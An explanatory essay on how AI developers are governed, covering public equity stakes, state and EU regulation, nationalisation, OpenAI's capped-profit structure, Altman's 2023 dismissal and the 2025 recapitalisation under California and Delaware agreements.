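In 2025 the US government took two different kinds of stake in industrial companies. It acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries no claim on profits but allows the president to veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A stake like the one in Intel would give the public part of an AI developer's gains. A golden share could let a public body veto the release of a model or the removal of a public purpose from the developer's charter.

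Governments can also pay for models of their own. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on more than 1,000 languages. A public model gives people an alternative to private ones, and its makers can serve languages with few paying customers. However, a public model does not directly restrain private developers, and Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models.

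Nationalisation would be the most far-reaching option. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian government commission ownership of America's nuclear materials and the plants that made them. In 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors under licence. The commission then had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974, largely because those jobs conflicted. A government that owned an AI developer would face the same conflict, since it would want the company to succeed but also have to decide whether its models were safe.

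| Measure | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law, effective at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Inspections, limits on sale and large fines | In force for general-purpose models |
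| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Bill in the US Senate |
| Board safety committee | Independent safety directors whom the company must keep | Academic proposal |
| Public equity stake | A share of profits, a veto or both | Proposal for AI developers; used in other US industries |
| Publicly owned models | An alternative to private models | Small examples, such as Apertus |
| Nationalisation | Direct government control | Proposal |

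### When the government is the danger

Public authority works only if officials serve the public, and the companies they regulate will try to influence them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Anthropic drew this criticism despite having a corporate structure meant to protect its mission from commercial pressure. Lawmakers need developers' expertise, so they cannot simply ignore what the companies propose.

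Legislatures are also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has moved faster, giving developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But a president who can impose such a demand without Congress may also be able to drop it or enforce it more strictly against companies that fall out of favour.

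A more serious fear is that a government will itself misuse AI. Officials who can block a release could demand political changes to a model as a condition of approval. If the state owned the developer, it could order those changes directly, or use the company's models to watch its critics. Private companies can sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, though Goldblatt doubts that any corporate form can protect a company from a determined government. This danger is a strong argument against nationalisation, but a weaker one against an independent regulator that must publish its reasons and defend them in court.

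National governments also fail to represent most of the people affected. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so the all-affected principle counts against Congress as well as corporate boards. Grant and Keohane point out that democracies favour their own citizens, and that the elections that make a government responsive at home can work against foreigners. Congress might accept a risk to the whole world to keep America's lead in AI. Even so, it answers to some 340 million people, and other countries can set rules for what companies sell within their borders. Grant and Keohane suggest improvements more modest than a world democracy, such as letting affected people comment on proposed rules. An American regulator could open its comment process to foreigners.

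### Controls inside and outside the company

Careful boards still matter when there is a regulator. In the example of the five developers, the chance that at least one board would release the dangerous model was about 67%. Suppose a regulator must also approve the model and has a 20% chance of wrongly doing so. If its mistakes are independent of the boards' mistakes, the chance of a release falls to about 13%. If the boards were careless and always applied for approval, the chance would be 20%. The 13% figure is probably too low, because the regulator and the boards might rely on the same flawed tests. A regulator that is too cautious could also keep a useful model from everyone.

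Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, including how to test models and who may use them, and that public law tends to copy their practices. In his account, the EU's AI Act largely reproduces the system of rules, reviews and monitoring that Microsoft had built for itself. Copying company practices makes the law more practical, but it also lets companies influence the standards by which regulators later judge them.

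Gadinis also describes a case in which a company's own rule failed. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. The safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders only deactivated the account, because the threat did not meet OpenAI's internal standard of "credible and imminent". In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Canadian government has since introduced a bill on online harms and is considering whether to require companies to report such threats. A reporting law would still depend on company staff to notice the danger, but company leaders would no longer decide which threats must be reported to the police.

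## Could a nonprofit control a capped-profit company? OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI tried to restrain itself through its own corporate structure years before any of these laws existed. From 2019, a nonprofit board with no duty to enrich investors had legal control of a business that needed billions of dollars and several hundred people with rare skills. Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 tested that control.

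### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known economic explanation of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that they solve "contract failure", which occurs when buyers cannot check the quality of a service. A family choosing a nursing home, for example, cannot see how the staff will treat their mother at night, and an owner who keeps every dollar saved has a reason to cut corners that the family will never notice. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits, so its managers gain less from cheating, which gives such buyers a reason to prefer it.

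AI development fits this theory rather well, because outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully a developer tested a model or what it did after a worrying result. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that, as a nonprofit, it would aim "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Donors and researchers had to trust that it would. Elon Musk put in $38 million in the early years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever later testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)).

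But contract failure cannot explain every nonprofit business. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits control Carlsberg and IKEA, whose customers can judge the quality of beer and furniture for themselves. They suggest that a sincere and specific purpose can partly substitute for shareholders, because it guides managers, motivates employees and gives them grounds to object when the organisation strays from it. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges Hansmann more directly and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other businesses. The ban on distributing profits removes one motive for cutting corners, but ambition or the desire to win a race may also lead a manager to cut them.

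### The capped-profit company

By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems needed the most computing power, and that the company would have to invest billions. OpenAI (2019) gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could sell investors a share of its future profits and offer employees something like start-up shares. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and Hwang and Lund agree that a pure nonprofit is a poor fit for a business that needs so much capital.

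OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest money but have little say. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain that the nonprofit wholly owned the company that served as general partner. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the partnership, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. Microsoft later bought 49% of a further subsidiary, but the same company also managed that subsidiary.

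Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of profit, and it opened with a large purple box warning that the partnership "may never make a profit". The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

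The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology would end at that point. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and cancel the company's obligations to its equity holders.

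On paper, this priority was stricter than a PBC's duty to balance interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, emphasises that OpenAI created it by contract, in the operating agreement.

### What the cap was worth

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit, but if it earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

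OpenAI argued that the cap would weaken the incentive to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap could have this effect only on investors who had already made, or confidently expected, a hundredfold return. Other investors gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as they would have in an ordinary company.

OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Microsoft was a later investor, but Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the hundredfold maximum to Microsoft's $13 billion investment and gets a limit of $1.3 trillion on its returns. The actual limit may have been lower, but even a twentyfold cap would have allowed Microsoft $260 billion.

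In 2020, Irpan asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* how anyone could know that the 100-fold cap would not later become 1,000-fold. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The table applies those rises to the same $10 million investment, assuming the stake would earn $5 billion without a cap.

| Yearly rises | Cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
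| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 times | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 | 120 times | $1.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 5 | 249 times | $2.49 billion | $2.51 billion |
| 9 | 516 times | $5 billion | Nothing |

After thirteen rises the cap would have passed 1,000 times. It never got that far, because the October 2025 recapitalisation abolished it.

### The OpenAI Charter

The agreements also gave priority to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly, and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

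The most unusual promise in OpenAI's charter is to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have had to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and how close it was, and people who had spent years competing with that rival might not have judged it generously.

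The OpenAI Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. The mission therefore required capital. If the board had refused Microsoft's billions to protect its independence, OpenAI might have fallen behind, and the board would have failed by the Charter's standard.

OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026. Euronews (2026) found that they put much less emphasis on AGI, and the newsletter essay *Their principles* notes that the new principles omit the promise to stop competing. OpenAI nevertheless left the 2018 document on its website.

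### Altman's dismissal and return

The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. *Non-profit motives* lists the six as three co-founders (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University). A majority could add or remove directors, and the board answered to nobody else. Sutskever and the three outsiders therefore had the four votes needed to remove a director.

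On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call at noon the next day. The directors dismissed Altman on that call. About twenty minutes later, they told Brockman that he would lose his board seat but keep his job, according to his account in Newsio's *Greg Brockman quits as president of OpenAI* (2023). The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (O'Brien, 2023). In its full statement, reproduced in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the board appealed to OpenAI's mission but gave no example of anything Altman had concealed.

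Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, tried to calm the staff with a memo, quoted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. He ruled out malfeasance and any problem with finances, safety or security, and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The memo may have reassured customers, but employees also learned from it that their chief executive had lost his job over something that sounded minor.

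Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks broke down over who would sit on the board, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a text exchange from those days that became famous at the 2026 trial, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026)). Late on Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

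By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Microsoft had assured every OpenAI employee of a job. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. The letter also claimed that the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The OpenAI Charter does count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve it, but the idea sounded absurd to people whose livelihoods depended on the company.

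The employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that outside investors were pulling out of such deals during the crisis and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Employees had stood to sell their shares for roughly 2.8 times the old price if the company survived.

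Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman regained his own board seat only in March 2024, after a law firm hired by the new board concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

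### What witnesses said in 2026

The directors' reasons became much clearer in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the judge then dismissed. Musk owned a competitor, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies by then. Still, Murati, Sutskever and the former directors described similar problems under oath.

Toner testified that Sutskever had approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year. Toner also testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty rather than on any one incident. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly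 informed. McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). In her most serious example, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026)). Lightcap's memo may have been right that no safety failure led to the dismissal, but a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot rely on what the chief executive says about it.

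David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, gave his opinion based on facts they asked him to assume. He said a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who misreports a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion, without properly assessing what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford, given that its stake was worth about $200 billion, Schizer answered that it could have had more.

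Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, questioned whether OpenAI had needed to depend on Microsoft. She said that commercial products needed enormous computing power but that the mission did not necessarily need it. The OpenAI Charter counts against her view, since it requires OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge. If she was right, the nonprofit risked its control by taking on investors to pay for computing power it could have done without.

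### Was the board's control illusory?

Aprill and colleagues think the directors acted responsibly if, as press reports suggested, they dismissed Altman because they could no longer supervise him. But Aprill and colleagues also conclude that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. On this reading, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI only as long as it did nothing that Altman, the staff and Microsoft strongly opposed.

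*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers an explanation based on "amoral drift", Hart and Zingales's term for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. A bidder that plans to make more money by polluting can offer a high price for a company. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs pollute before a bidder can replace them.

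OpenAI's structure blocked this route, because nobody could buy control from the nonprofit. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", people and companies that supply something OpenAI cannot do without and also own a claim on its profits. Employees on an ordinary salary tend to prefer a stable employer to a reckless one. A large equity stake gives them a reason to take more risk, and skilled AI researchers are scarce, so they need not fear unemployment if the risk goes wrong. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

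OpenAI could hardly have avoided paying staff in equity, since start-ups rarely have enough cash to compete for scarce talent. One option in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a dangerous flaw might appear years after the shares had been paid out. A company could also pay staff in cash by issuing bonds that need not be repaid if it keeps to its social mission, but few investors would want to buy billions of dollars' worth of them.

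The employees' equity does not prove that money motivated them in November 2023. Some may have been loyal to Altman, angry that the board would not explain itself, or convinced that the mission needed him. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from a valuation of $80 billion or more. That is fair, but their financial stake makes it hard to infer either greed or principle from the letter. Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman is hard to explain by money alone, since he also held equity, which he valued at about $7 billion by 2026.

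### Or did the board use a real power badly?

The dismissal took effect. No investor or court reversed it, and Altman returned only when the directors agreed to terms. He and Brockman lost their board seats, and one of the directors who had voted against him stayed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that during the talks Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. He would have had little reason to offer this if the directors had no power.

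The directors also made mistakes that their legal position did not require. They gave the staff no example of what Altman had done, and they chose an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. They told Microsoft, whose computers the company depended on, only around the time of the announcement. Although Sutskever had thought about the problem for a year, the board did not have a lasting successor or a convincing public explanation ready. Even *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which doubts that any such structure can hold, allows that the directors may simply have misjudged the staff and Microsoft.

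Nonprofits control large businesses elsewhere. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Denmark's roughly 1,400 foundations that control businesses account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity. But if the Carlsberg Foundation forced out Carlsberg's chief executive, the company would still have its breweries. Much of OpenAI's value lay in what several hundred people knew, and Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology, was offering to hire them all.

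The claim that the board's control was illusory seems too strong, because a board without power could not have removed Altman even briefly. The other reading is too optimistic if it implies that a better public explanation would have been enough. Dismissing a popular chief executive just before a share sale was probably the hardest use the board could have made of its power, so the outcome shows that this power was limited without showing where the limit was.

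### Evidence that could settle it

Nearly all employees signed the letter, so the order in which they signed would be more informative than the final list. If people with large stakes signed first and newcomers with little equity followed under pressure, that would support the superstakeholder account. If most signed only after the board refused to explain itself, the dismissal might have held with better communication. Messages between employees that weekend could help show which happened.

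If Microsoft's contracts allowed it to withhold computing power after a change of chief executive, the board's control depended on Microsoft's consent from the start. If Microsoft had to keep supplying OpenAI whoever ran it, the directors could have held out longer than they did. It is also unclear whether Microsoft could have hired some 700 people on comparable pay, or whether the offer was partly a bluff.

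The board's record before the crisis may be the best evidence of whether it controlled the company. If directors had delayed a launch or rejected a lucrative deal, and managers had complied, the board would have had working control. Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter suggests that it did not, at least over OpenAI's most important product. The board could not block a launch it learned about afterwards, so dismissing the chief executive may have been the only power it had left.

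A second attempt would be even more informative. If a board published its evidence, prepared a successor and secured its supply of computing power, but still had to reverse its decision within a week, it would be hard to keep blaming the failure on the directors' tactics.

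## What the public gained and lost when OpenAI was restructured

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A public-benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would have owned some of its shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped this plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, but it exchanged its claim on all profits above the investors' caps for 26% of the shares.

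### Ten months of objections

OpenAI argued that the first plan would give the nonprofit more money to spend on the mission if the company succeeded. Critics replied that the mission also depended on decisions inside the company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a rich nonprofit would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). A nonprofit that paid for medical research could do little about how OpenAI priced its models or made them safe.

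Competitors objected too. Musk was already suing OpenAI, and *The News International* reported that Meta had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the change. In February 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but the offer was awkward for the company because the press had recently valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. A nonprofit that controls a company's board can therefore protect the managers from a takeover as well as protect the company's mission.

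Two campaigns appealed to the attorneys general in April 2025. More than a dozen foundations, nonprofits and labour leaders signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked Bonta to sue OpenAI and move its charitable assets to independent organisations. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI itself. On this view, the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public if it gave up control over how OpenAI develops AGI.

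On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this partly to prompting by Bonta and by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had opened a review the previous October. Not For Private Gain was not satisfied, because the directors of an ordinary PBC have no duty to put the mission first. In September, after a preliminary agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject that plan as well. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

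### What charity law protects

American law treats a charity's property as permanently committed to its purpose. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), which the petition cites, California's Supreme Court held that a charitable corporation could not legally divert its assets to non-charitable purposes. If a charity changes its function or tax status, the doctrine of *cy pres* requires it to use its assets for a purpose close to the original one. Donors gave money for that original purpose, and taxpayers supported it through tax relief.

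A charity may sell its property or own a business, provided it receives fair value. The dispute was therefore about which assets OpenAI's nonprofit had and what it received for them. According to the petition, those assets include the staff, research and computing resources that the nonprofit moved into the capped-profit company in 2019. The petition argues that the transfer was lawful only because the nonprofit's board controlled that company, and that the events of November 2023 showed that the board no longer did.

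OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answers that the nonprofit was paid fairly in 2019. An independent valuer priced the assets, and the nonprofit received a capped stake of that value, plus a claim on whatever remained after everyone else reached their caps. OpenAI's lawyers conclude that these equity interests have been the nonprofit's main charitable assets since then. This is a good answer about 2019, but it makes the price paid in 2025 more important, because if the claim on above-cap profits was a charitable asset, the nonprofit needed fair value for giving it up.

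### The health insurers' precedent

The petitioners wanted Bonta to do what California did in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Doctors and hospitals had founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in the 1930s to insure people regardless of their health, and states had given them tax breaks in return.

Governing's *Stinging the Blues* recounts that California's Blue Cross plan first offered $100 million to charity. Gary Mendoza, the state official who had to approve the conversion, rejected the offer. After negotiations that took up most of his three-year term, the company gave its full market value of $3.2 billion, partly in shares, to two new health foundations. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013) adds that the state hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how the foundations should be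 governed. The insurer withstood the payment, and its share price had roughly tripled by the time Governing reported on it.

Other states got much less. Nevada's regulators let a Colorado plan take over the local plan without first valuing the local plan's assets, and the state received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Virginia negotiated $175 million and put it into the state's general fund. The legal principle was much the same everywhere, but the result depended on whether an official insisted on a proper valuation.

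The Blue Cross precedent had supporters on both sides of the OpenAI dispute. The California Endowment, one of the two foundations created with the Blue Cross money, still has more than $3 billion. Its chief executive signed the petition, while OpenAI had appointed the Endowment's former chief executive, Robert Ross, to a commission advising its nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyers said the comparison with the conversions of health insurers failed because the nonprofit was not converting to a for-profit company and would keep control of the business. They also pointed out that the earlier cases relied on a statute about health facilities. The point about control is stronger, since the new health foundations did not run the insurers. OpenAI's nonprofit also never had a claim to the whole company, because investors had put in billions. But the insurers' foundations received everything their predecessors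 had owned and had their own boards, while OpenAI's nonprofit received part of the company and kept a board made up almost entirely of the company's directors.

### What California obtained

California Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for promises from OpenAI, in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated 27 October. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

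On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests (clause 8). This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance. In the earlier example of a board that delays a dangerous model at a cost of $2 billion, OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion. On all other issues, they balance the three interests like the directors of any other PBC.

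How much the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define precisely. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, expects OpenAI to classify most decisions about prices, partnerships, launch dates and computing power as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

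The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release (clause 11). OpenAI Group must also give the committee, by contract, an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions (clause 9). This right is based on the committee's earlier powers, which are in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

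**Overlapping boards.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board and observes OpenAI Group's meetings without a vote (clause 10). One more director had to leave OpenAI Group's board within a year (clause 14). All the other Foundation directors sit on both boards, which OpenAI says is "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap makes decisions quicker, but it weakens the Foundation's oversight, because a director who votes for a risky launch at OpenAI Group must later judge, as a Foundation director, whether to remove the people who voted for it.

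Directors with both roles must take annual training on their separate duties (clause 21). The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, but that board itself decides who qualifies (clause 15).

**Public reports.** OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (clause 17). Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The memorandum does not require an outside audit or set standards for the report, so OpenAI can choose what to measure.

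**Notice of changes.** The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California (clause 19). The notice must include all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general has no veto under this clause, and would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop a change. The notice period could leave as little as three weeks to study a deal, whereas Jennings spent more than a year on the recapitalisation.

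The memorandum also opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and OpenAI promises to keep both headquarters in the state as long as its boards' duties allow (clause 1). An attorney general has good reason to want this for the people who elected him. But the nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity, and most people gain nothing from where its offices are.

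### Who can remove the directors?

Clause 2 gives the Foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives the Foundation the power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Not For Private Gain traces this omission to OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which lets shareholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

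The shareholders could not easily use this power at first. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it to reach two-thirds of the total, which would be impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation's percentage will probably fall as OpenAI sells new shares. If it fell to 15%, about 78% of the other shares would be enough.

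Shareholders who removed a director could not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can appoint one. They could still make directors cautious about sacrificing profit, as Danone's investors did when they pressed its board to remove Emmanuel Faber. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use this removal power against directors who cared too much about the mission.

Dismissing the chief executive now takes a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which describes evidence from the Musk trial. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. If there are eight such directors, six must agree, rather than the five needed for a majority. The Foundation could get round this by replacing directors who refused, but most of the people making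 that decision would be OpenAI Group directors themselves.

The Foundation's control depends on its special Class N shares. Clause 7 requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval for any change that would weaken these shares, for a sale of the business, and for most new shares that would carry votes for directors. The Foundation's board may still choose to give up its Class N shares, and the clause does not protect the public if it does.

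### Delaware's terms and the wording of the mission

Jennings issued a separate Statement of No Objection for Delaware, and her main conditions match California's. The Foundation keeps the power to appoint directors, safety decisions must be based on the mission alone, and the safety committee can halt releases. Her statement does not include the promise to stay in California. Delaware also secured the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's research, models and staff. Under California's version of this term, the company must provide what the Foundation reasonably needs without charge, and if they disagree, the Foundation's board decides (clause 13).

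Both attorneys general required OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit and to adopt the 2018 OpenAI Charter as its guide to pursuing that mission. This preserved the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company more firmly if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

Reports that OpenAI changed its mission are partly right, but they concern different documents. The nonprofit's original 2015 certificate stated that its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI later removed the open-source commitment. The petitioners call that amendment an unlawful diversion of assets donated for the earlier purpose, though they concede that there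 are reasons to worry about open-source AI. By April 2025, before the restructuring, the certificate stated the present purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

In early 2026, news stories reported that OpenAI had deleted the word "safely" from its mission. The word had appeared in the nonprofit's short description of its mission on its annual tax return, not in the purpose that the attorneys general protected. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission since the restructuring, but reports that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. That wording matters because a company with that mission could never fulfil it by stopping its own work to help a rival.

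### The nonprofit's money before and after

Before the recapitalisation, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and the claim on all profits above the caps. Afterwards it held ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, some of which it can in principle sell to pay for grants. Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old arrangement, it might have waited many years for investors to reach their caps. By September 2026, its stake was worth close to $200 billion.

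The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It will receive those shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives, under a formula OpenAI has not published.

The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the cap. But Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution. The old claim created a similar incentive, so the problem is not entirely new.

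### A worked comparison

The following example is hypothetical, because OpenAI never disclosed how much it could owe its capped investors and employees in total. Suppose the total was $400 billion. If the company is worth V billion dollars, the old nonprofit would receive whatever is left after the capped claims, or V − 400. The new one has 0.26V. They are equal when:

V − 400 = 0.26V, so V = 400 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 541

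The nonprofit is therefore better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI is worth less than about $541 billion, and worse off above that.

| Value of OpenAI | Old nonprofit | New nonprofit, before the warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| $541 billion | $141 billion | $141 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion |
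| $5 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

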